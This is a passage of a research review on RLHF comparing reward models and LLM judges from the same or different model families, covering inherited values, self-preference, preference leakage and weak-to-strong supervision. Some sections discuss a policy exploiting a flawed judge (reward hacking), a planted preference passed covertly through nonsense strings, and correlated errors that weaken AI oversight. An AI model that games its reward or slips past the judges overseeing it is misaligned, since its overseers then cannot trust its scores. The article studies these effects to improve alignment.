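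With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of about 85,500 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting token. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly grew with model size. All 21 comparisons used the "greatest thing ever" question, so they show that this contrast is consistent across sizes but not how far it extends to other values.

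### How much preference data removes the lean

To isolate the base model's influence, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. If the two reward models disagree, at least one has a preference that the comparisons don't justify.

During training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages" more highly.

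The researchers then trained reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and closing it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons.

That figure doesn't hold generally. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and that preference did not fade during training on Skywork. After 106,000 comparisons from the second dataset, it still differed from both of the others. The researchers also found a striking gap between two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those developers' training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its values.

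Ordinary preference data may contain little information about values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) found that the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular preference datasets, usually took nearly the same stance. Most pairs differed in style, such as tone or wordiness. Training on such pairs probably does little to change any values a reward model inherited from its base model.

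### From a reward model's lean to a policy's

The log-odds formula suggests that a reward model from the policy's own family should reinforce the policy's lean, and that one from a family with the opposite lean should offset it. This is plausible, but the word rankings show only that the families' reward models differ, not that they push the policy in opposite directions.

The distinction can be seen with two invented policies, one that mentions communion in 80 per cent of its answers to questions about what matters in life and one that does so in 20 per cent. Suppose the ideal is 50 per cent and $\beta = 1$. In both cases below, the Gemma-based reward model gives communion one point more than the Llama-based one does:

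| Bonus for communion (Gemma-based, Llama-based) | Policy | Before training | After Gemma-based reward | After Llama-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −0.5 | Gemma | 80% | 87% | 71% |
| +0.5, −0.5 | Llama | 20% | 29% | 13% |
| +1.5, +0.5 | Gemma | 80% | 95% | 87% |
| +1.5, +0.5 | Llama | 20% | 53% | 29% |

In the first case, each reward model makes its own family's policy worse and the other family's better. In the second, the Llama-based reward model moves the Gemma policy further from the ideal, though not as far as the Gemma-based one would. It also improves the Llama policy, despite coming from the same family.

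The counts of top-scoring words look more like the second case, since communion words outnumbered agency words for both families. This is weak evidence, because the question may have more good communion answers than agency answers. Ranks also don't measure how many points a reward model adds for communion, so they can't be used to predict the size of a shift at a given $\beta$.

### Do values in the reward reach the policy?

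Policies can pick up values from a reward when the reward weights them heavily enough. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from 89 separately scored criteria, including how far an answer argues for liberal and for conservative positions. They used it to choose the best of several candidate answers to each question, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B on the chosen answers. All three models leaned liberal under the original weights on the criteria. Raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument moved all three towards conservative positions, including on topics left out of training.

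The added conservative weight was a complementary bias for policies with a liberal lean, at least until they reached neutrality. But the researchers could make that weight as strong as they liked, whereas a lean that a reward model inherits from its base model may be weak. Each policy's own base model also supplied both the scores and the initial weights, so the experiment never tested scores from one model family on a policy from another.

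Bhatia and colleagues found that even an explicit preference for a stance may do little under PPO. They had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on topics such as immigration and abortion. Some runs treated the supporting answers as preferred and others the opposing ones. The policies were Llama-3 3B and Qwen-3 4B, both already fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, which had left them mostly neutral. PPO used a separate reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Averaged over 11 topics, the share of answers taking the rewarded stance changed by these amounts:

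| Policy and method | Trained to support | Trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, PPO | 0 points | +5 points |
| Qwen, PPO | −2 points | +1 point |
| Llama, DPO | +42 points | +49 points |
| Qwen, DPO | +44 points | +23 points |

Under PPO, the policies barely changed, so these runs probably ended far short of the exact solution. The changes were larger with smaller KL coefficients. If comparisons designed to teach a stance have so little effect, a bias inherited from a base model could easily go unnoticed in a similar run.

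Direct preference optimization (DPO) shifted both policies substantially. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it strengthens a stance the policy already holds more readily than it instils the opposite one. The averages fit that conclusion for Qwen but not for Llama, which shifted slightly more when trained to oppose. The same comparisons affected the two families differently, but the experiment doesn't show whether their starting values caused the difference.

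### One reward model and two families

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a cross-family test of values, though it had a different purpose. It measured how models balance honesty against kindness. In one example, someone who has baked a cake asks another person for an opinion. The model is told how many stars out of five that person would really give the cake, and chooses a reply from eight phrases such as "not amazing".

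The researchers fitted a model of polite speech, originally developed for people, to these choices. It treats the appeal of a phrase $u$, when the true opinion is $s$, as a weighted sum:

$$U(u;s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u;s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u;\phi).$$

The first term rewards informing the listener, and the second rewards making the listener feel good. The third rewards appearing to strike a particular balance between the two, described by $\phi$, which ranges from 0 (appearing purely kind) to 1 (appearing purely informative). People asked to be informative had a $\phi$ of 0.49.

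Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two preference datasets with both PPO and DPO, in eight runs. Values shifted most in the first quarter of training. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, whichever dataset or method the researchers used, and less on appearances. Training on UltraFeedback raised the weight on information and training on HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness, but neither dataset made the two families' overall profiles converge. The researchers conclude that the choice of base model may matter more than the dataset or the method. The developers had already instruction-tuned both models, so some of the difference may come from that stage.

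All four PPO runs used one reward model, ArmoRM, which Christian and colleagues list as built on Llama 3, so it came from the same model family as the Llama policies but not the Qwen policies. Under PPO, $\phi$ ended near 0.7 for both policies with both datasets. Under DPO, Qwen's $\phi$ rose to almost 1 while Llama's stayed lower.

Qwen thus ended with a more balanced $\phi$ under a Llama-based reward model than without one, as the idea of offsetting predicts. But any shared reward model could make two policies more alike, whatever its family. PPO's KL coefficient was only 0.001, compared with 0.1 for DPO, so it did very little to keep a policy close to its starting point. A fair test would also need a Qwen-based reward model, which Murthy and colleagues did not include. The two policies' other weights still differed under PPO, so if ArmoRM did offset Qwen's lean, it did so on only one of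 four measures.

### A preference hidden in nonsense

A shared model family might also have effects that a list of value words would not reveal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) made a language model prefer one animal and used it as a judge while training small Llama and Qwen policies with GRPO. The policies wrote only invented syllables or numbers, and the reward was the probability that the judge assigned to that text. To isolate the effect of the animal, they paired each run with another that started from the same weights but used a judge that preferred a different animal.

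When the judge was the policy's own base model, the policy's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 combinations that the researchers could test, even though the animal's name never appeared during training. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. Their explanation is that a judge's preference for an animal slightly raises its scores for particular strings, and that these strings differ between model families. Reinforcing them would then change the policy's preference only if the strings and the preference are linked in the same way inside the policy.

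If inherited values are also passed on this way, a reward model from the policy's own family could strengthen a shared tendency more than we would expect from its scores for value words, and a reward model from another family could not offset it in the same way. However, the effects were tiny. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent and rarely altered the policy's answers. The researchers had also planted the preference, and the judge was not a reward model trained on comparisons.

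### The experiment that would decide it

No published experiment appears to combine two families of policy with two families of reward model and then measure values. Christian and colleagues have released the reward models from their controlled runs, so much of the material for such an experiment exists. A researcher could train a Gemma policy and a Llama policy on each of the two reward models that learned from the Skywork comparisons, whose leanings still differed after training. All four combinations would need the same KL coefficient, preferably a small one, and several random seeds each. The researcher would also need to put the two reward models' scores on a common scale, using one shared set of answers.

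A test should measure how often each policy appeals to communion or agency in open-ended answers, before and after training. Each policy also needs a comparison run with the lean toward communion or agency removed from the reward.

The log-odds formula predicts that replacing the Llama-based reward model with the Gemma-based one raises the log-odds of communion by the same amount in both policies. If neither policy changes, the inherited lean is too weak to matter at that strength of training. If the two policies change by different amounts, sharing a model family with the reward model may have a further effect. This could come through Kim and Choi's hidden route, or from a reward model's preference for its own family's style, which Fein and colleagues warn could inflate a policy's rewards regardless of the quality of its answers.

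Calling either lean a correction also requires a target, such as how often people appeal to communion when they answer the same questions. If both policies already appeal to communion more often than people do, the Gemma-based reward model would be the worse choice for both, even the Llama policy.

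## Reward models and policies from the same or different families

Malik and colleagues recommend building the reward model from the same lineage as the policy, because a mismatch eliminated most of their policy's improvement. Fein and colleagues, however, warn that a reward model biased toward its own base model's style may overrate a policy built from that model. The recommendation is based on training runs, whereas the warning is based only on measurements of reward models. Both could be right, since a reward model from the same lineage can train a policy more effectively and still overrate its answers.

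### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their own reward models. The Allen Institute for AI had made this open model by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The PPO runs used prompts from the Tulu preference data and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint across several training settings.

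Most of the reward models started from a Tulu model. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the assistant that Meta built on the same pretrained network. "Another lineage" therefore means different post-training here, and both lineages belong to the Llama family. The reward models learned from the Tulu preference data (270,000 comparisons), the Skywork data (80,000) or both:

| Starting network and comparisons | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
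|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with Tulu data or both | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct, with Tulu data | 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct, with both | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

The other three reward models came from runs with deliberately flipped preferences. The best of them scored only 42.0 on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it reached 56.4, as high as with any Llama-based reward model.

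Some of the runs differ only in the reward model's starting network. With the Tulu data and identical settings, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 with two Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 with the Llama-based one. With both datasets, it scored 60.4 with the Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 with the two Llama-based ones. Starting the reward model from a Llama network instead of a Tulu one therefore lowered the score by 3 to 6 points, while the whole improvement from a Tulu-based reward model was only about 6. Scores from reward models with the same listed settings differed by at most 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

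Two of the nine successful reward models started from the final Tulu model, which had been through two further stages of training. They did about as well as those that started from the policy itself, so the reward model and the policy didn't have to match exactly.

The choice of comparisons mattered less. At the same settings, a Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data reached 58.5, a drop of 1 to 2 points. Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data did not lower the score. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the prompts used for the reward model and those used for PPO, but the datasets also differ in size and in who wrote the answers, with the Tulu data including some from the policy itself.

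Using a reward model from a different lineage did not lower best-of-N scores. The Llama-based reward models gave the three highest best-of-16 averages of all 17, even though the candidate answers came from the Tulu policy. Training only on Skywork data did lower best-of-N scores, with a matched score of 49.2, compared with 53.0 and 53.6 with the Tulu data. The two mismatches therefore seem to work differently. A reward model that never saw the Tulu data was worse at picking out the policy's good answers, while the Llama-based ones picked them out well but still gave poor results when used to train the policy.

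Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leading reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This is sound advice for a Tulu policy. But they trained no Llama Instruct policy, so their results can't show whether the Llama-based reward models work well with Llama policies or work poorly for PPO in general.

### Do reward models favour their own family?

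An appendix to the same paper gives a reason for caution about matching. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank answers from eight language models to each of 977 prompts. They then tested whether a reward model ranked its own base model's answers higher than other reward models did. Since every reward model judged the same answers, differences in quality between the eight language models can't explain the result.

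Tulu-, Llama- and Qwen-based reward models all favoured answers from models in their own lineage. The researchers call the preference slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on Tulu data also favoured Tulu answers more strongly than reward models trained on Skywork data.

If a reward model gave the same bonus to every answer from its own family, the bonus would have no effect on PPO. PPO compares only answers from one policy, so every score would rise by the same amount, which leaves the exact solution unchanged. A preference for the family matters only if it favours some of the policy's answers over others. If it favours the most typical ones, it acts like the bonus for familiar text and is a reinforcing bias.

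Fein and colleagues measured something closer to this. They took 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts, written by 24 language models, and computed how likely each answer was under ten other models. To separate a model's style from text that every model finds likely, they compared its log-probability per byte with the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\frac{\log P_p(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

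A positive value means that model $m$ finds the answer unusually likely. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this quantity and the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute size and ran from −0.23 to 0.37. These are the results for three of the ten styles, each with a margin of error of about 0.02 or 0.03:

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B style | Qwen3-8B style | Qwen2.5-7B style |
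|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Allen Institute, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

All five reward models favoured the Qwen2.5-7B style most, regardless of their base model. The first two rows are the best test of own-family preference because the same developer trained both reward models with the same pipeline. Changing the base from Llama to Qwen lowered the three correlations by 0.01 or 0.02, which is within the margin of error. If each reward model favoured its own base, the Qwen correlation should have risen. The smallest Skywork model scored text in its own base model's style slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.05.

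The Llama-based Skywork model had correlations of about −0.2 with the styles of both Llama 2 models, so it tended to give lower scores to an older style from its own family. DeBERTa had positive correlations with the Llama 2 styles, and its most negative correlation was with Gemma-2-9B.

These correlations don't control for quality, and they pool answers to different prompts, so they may overstate or understate the effect within one policy's answers. Still, they give little reason to treat a shared model family as the main danger. The warning from Fein and colleagues about familiar phrasing seems most relevant to a Qwen2.5-7B policy, even one trained with a Llama-based reward model. Fein and colleagues also found that their simple method for removing length bias did not work for style, because style was too entangled with other signals.

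Results are just as mixed for language models used as judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three did neither. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found positive self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but negative self-bias in Llama 3 8B. It detected no preference among Llama or Mistral judges for other models in their family.

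*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share a preference for machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. But it cites an experiment with four open model families in which judges favored their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own answers.

Some developers mix model families as a precaution. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a Qwen policy, a Gemma model to evaluate features of the policy's answers, and a Gemini model to judge the results. The paper notes that this reduces self-preference but does not remove the judge's stylistic preferences.

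### A model that judges its own training

The closest possible match is a policy that supplies its own reward. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. The paper's reward models are generative, meaning they write out a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. One copy of Qwen3-8B was the policy, and another, with no reward-model training, was the judge. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one that a different model, STEP3-VL-10B, had written in advance. The policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer was longer than the reference by more than a set limit, which ranged from 40 to 60 per cent depending on length.

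| Benchmark | Before training | Judged by Qwen3-8B | Judged by Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.6 | 77.7 | 76.1 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 67.6 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.8 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.0 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| WildBench (chat) | 72.8 | 79.4 | 83.7 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
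| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 53.9 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The policy improved by 4.2 points on average, with nearly all of the gain on the last three benchmarks. It lost 1 to 3 points on three of the four maths, science and code tests. Language models grade the chat benchmarks, so a style that they and Qwen both favor could account for some of the gain.

The result shows that a policy can improve even when its judge shares all of its preferences. A model may recognize a better answer more often than it writes one, and training can then make the better answers more common. Lai and colleagues did not report a comparison with an equally capable judge from another family, so the experiment doesn't show that self-judging works as well. The larger Qwen judge did better by one point.

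The outside reference answer also changes the effect of self-preference. Suppose two of the policy's answers are one point apart in quality, and the weaker one is as good as the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they beat the reference 50 and 73 per cent of the time. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, their average rewards differ by 0.46. If the judge adds two points to both answers because they are in its own style, they win 88 and 95 per cent of the time, and the difference shrinks to 0.14. Self-preference would then slow learning without pushing the policy in a new direction, at least while all its answers have the same style.

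Judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model, and separately with Qwen3-14B. The two judges scored 88.5 and 87.9 respectively on their version of RewardBench 2. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the downstream tests. A policy can exploit a judge that chooses the right answer for a bad reason, and RRM-32B did this more often. On one set of human comparisons, 59 per cent of its correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

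### What could explain the lineage effect?

A difference in tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can't explain Malik and colleagues' results, because all 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer. A shared tokenizer also isn't necessary for successful training. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used one Llama-based reward model to train both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama policies gained 17 to 25 points on an average of three chat benchmarks, and the Qwen policies gained 15 to 19. When training started directly from the base models, Qwen gained about 5 points more than Llama.

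All these runs used a reward model from the same family, so a simple benefit from matching can't explain why the advantage switched between policy families. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned its instruction-following version for such benchmarks. The large gains don't directly contradict the results of Malik and colleagues, whose nine tasks test much more than chat. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen without a reasoning step, its chat average rose by 15 points, but its score for following precise instructions fell by 2 points.

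Prompt mismatch can't explain the lineage effect, because the loss remained when the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models were trained on the same comparisons. Different values inherited from pretraining are also an unlikely cause. Christian and colleagues found such differences between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, but Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained network.

Another possibility is that the Llama-based reward models misjudged the policy's answers. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models' judgements of a policy's answers disagreed with human preferences 35 per cent of the time. However, the Llama-based reward models did very well at choosing among the Tulu policy's initial answers, and their Tulu training data had included answers from that policy.

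The Llama-based reward models could have become unreliable later, as PPO changed the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them, even with unlimited training data. But this problem also applied to the Tulu-based reward models, and nobody measured whether they were more accurate on the new answers. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint of each run, so their results would include an early gain even if the policy later got worse. The Llama-based reward models therefore seem to have improved the policy little from the start.

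Reward scale remains a plausible explanation. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, whereas PPO also depends on their size relative to the KL penalty. A reward model with narrowly spaced scores could therefore do well at best-of-N but barely change a policy in PPO training. Scales vary a lot between reward models. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between preferred and rejected answers of 2.8 points for a Llama-based reward model from Malik and colleagues, and 10.7 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B-based one.

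Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 and still found the loss. That coefficient makes optimization only about 1.5 times as strong, so it wouldn't correct a fourfold difference in scale. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, but Malik and colleagues describe no such step. The spread of scores over the policy's own answers also matters, and a common scale across all answers doesn't equalize that spread.

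The preferences of the Llama-based reward models might also actually conflict with Tulu's. The reward models might favor traits that make Tulu's answers worse on the nine tasks, and choosing among 16 of its ordinary answers might not bring those traits out. Malik and colleagues' results can't separate this from a problem of scale. Measuring the rise in proxy reward and the KL divergence from the starting policy for each run would help tell them apart. If both stayed small, the reward had barely affected the policy. If both grew while the task scores didn't change, the policy had learned something that doesn't count toward the task scores.

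A method in *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) could make the test more precise. It recovers the implicit reward that a policy learned in training and measures how well that reward predicts a given reward model's scores. If a policy trained with a Llama-based reward model had learned little of that model's reward, the training would be at fault, not the preferences.

### Knowing a policy's answers and sharing its tastes

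"Matching" can mean that a reward model distinguishes the policy's good answers from its bad ones, or that it favours the answers the policy already tends to give. Both can come from a shared lineage, but they have different effects. Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and set $\beta = 1$. One invented reward model gives the right answer two extra points. Another adds only the log-probability of each answer under the reference policy, and a third does both:

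| Right answers before training | Knows the right answer | Shares the policy's taste | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| 70% | 95% | 84% | 98% |

A reward model's knowledge improves both policies, but taste that it shares with a policy helps the one that is usually right and harms the one that is usually wrong. Shared taste could therefore have contributed to the success of the Tulu-based reward models, which trained the Tulu policy better than the Llama-based ones did, despite being worse at choosing among its answers. This would require the Tulu policy's most typical answers to be its better ones, which Malik and colleagues did not test.

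A developer can give a reward model this knowledge without using the policy's model family, for instance by training the reward model on the policy's own answers. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used answers from a large and varied pool of models. They first trained reward models to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model, then fine-tuned them on human rankings. During policy training, the reward model scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt, so the reference answer supplies much of the standard. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3 and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.5 to 70.5, though good reference answers may account for much of the gain.

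## Training on labels from a model that errs differently

Whether a supervisor complements a student depends on how much their errors overlap. Model family is only a rough guide to this, since errors can match across families and differ within one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They then tested whether judges favour models whose errors resemble their own, and whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose errors differ from the student's.

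### Measuring shared mistakes

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. The researchers' measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), removes this effect:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}.$$

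Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would do so on questions with $k$ options. The last term assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly.

Take 100 four-option questions and two models that each answer 80 correctly. Chance agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 0.653$, and CAPA depends on where the 20 errors fall:

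| Errors of the two models | Agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1 |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 80% | 0.42 |
| Independent | 65.3% | 0 |
| Never on the same question | 60% | −0.15 |

An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each answer is right, so it gives the first two rows the same top score. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, their agreement on that question is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. The accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ are replaced by each model's average probability for the correct option.

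### Judges that share a model's mistakes

In the first experiment, up to 39 language models answered 8,707 hard questions in free text. Nine judges, also language models, marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge were measured using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Qwen2.5-72B passed 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 against 41 per cent). Across all the models, similarity to the judge correlated with the judge's score at 0.84 on average. Much of that correlation reflects ability, since better models deserve higher scores and also resemble a good judge more. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges.

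Shared ignorance could produce this pattern without any favouritism. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept the mistakes it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, isolated this effect by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking the others. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In training, such a judge would reward the wrong answers it shares with the policy, which is a reinforcing bias. A judge that makes different mistakes from the policy would catch more of these answers.

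Familiar wording also contributes to models' preference for answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models judged one another's answers. Judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text, and controlling for this reduced the family preference by 61 per cent. Reward models seem to have only a slight preference of this kind.

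### Preference leakage

A student can also acquire a judge's preferences from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o or by Gemini 1.5, then had both models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under the judge that wrote its training answers exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. A student that wins 60 per cent of comparisons under that judge and 40 per cent under the other has a score of 20 per cent.

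| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different series | 2.8% |

Because both judges compared the same students, differences in the students' quality can't explain the scores. But the effect isn't universal. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, the score was −0.1 per cent for Mistral students and 1.7 per cent for Qwen students. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

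A judge from another family may therefore still reinforce the policy's biases if the policy learned to write from that judge's text. The training method also affects leakage, which fell to 5.2 per cent when the students learned from the judges' comparisons through DPO instead of imitating their answers.

### A student that outgrows its supervisor

The second experiment used weak-to-strong training, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new questions. A larger model trains on those labels, including the mistakes, and often ends up more accurate than the small one.

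Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 yes/no language tasks. They measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before training it on the supervisor's labels. Students gained more accuracy when the pair was less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. After controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation fell to −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the remaining variation.

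The weaker figure is more reliable, but controlling for the accuracy gap may not remove all of the confounding. A student that knows nothing about a task and answers 50/50 has a CAPA of exactly zero with any supervisor, and it also has the most room to improve.

Similarity also varied much more between tasks than between pairs of models on the same task. The result therefore shows that students gain more on tasks where they differ from their supervisors. It is much weaker evidence that a given student would gain more from a less similar supervisor. The researchers also dropped three weaker supervisors after some students lost accuracy by learning from them, so the published correlation leaves out cases where the supervisor was different but worse. They acknowledge that they have not shown causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

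Theory gives a reason to expect the effect. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor that identifies cars by their bodywork and a student that can recognize the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about bodywork act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many labels.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for squared error and linear students. In the simplest case, the student's error is what would remain after training on perfect labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce. They describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that one can't always tell from unlabelled data which supervisor is better for a student, because two situations that call for opposite choices can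 look identical without correct labels.

### Complementary knowledge and the ceiling

The usual explanation of weak-to-strong gains is elicitation, meaning that the supervisor's labels bring out knowledge the student already had. Goel and colleagues argue that students also pick up complementary knowledge, things the supervisor knows and the student doesn't. To separate the two, they trained the same students on correct labels as a measure of everything that elicitation could achieve. These are averages over all 180 combinations of task and pair:

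| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or correctly trained student right | 89.2% |

Earlier work treated the fourth row as the ceiling. Goel and colleagues propose the fifth, which counts a question as answerable if either model gets it right. The student trained on the supervisor's labels was right on 71.9 per cent of the test questions that the correctly trained student got right and the supervisor got wrong, which Goel and colleagues credit to elicitation. It was right on 42.2 per cent of the questions where the reverse was true, which they credit to complementary knowledge, and on about 12 per cent of those that both got wrong.

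By subtraction, the supervisor alone was right on about 3 per cent of test questions, so complementary knowledge added roughly one point of accuracy. Some of that may be luck. The researchers found that retraining a model on a different half of the correct labels changes about a tenth of its answers. If two such versions are equally accurate, each is right on half of the questions where they differ, so counting a question as correct when either version gets it right would raise accuracy by 5 points. That is more than the 2.9-point gap between the two ceilings, even though the two versions' base models have the same knowledge.

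Reaching the higher ceiling would also require knowing which model to trust on each question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how hard that is. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models tested answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to get closer to the ceiling by training the student to predict whether it knows an answer and using the supervisor's label only when it predicts that it doesn't.

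### Are models' errors converging?

Goel and colleagues warn that useful differences between models may be disappearing. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, most steeply among instruction-tuned models.

Kim and colleagues independently found the same trend. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate pairs shared more errors, even after accounting for the models' developers and sizes.

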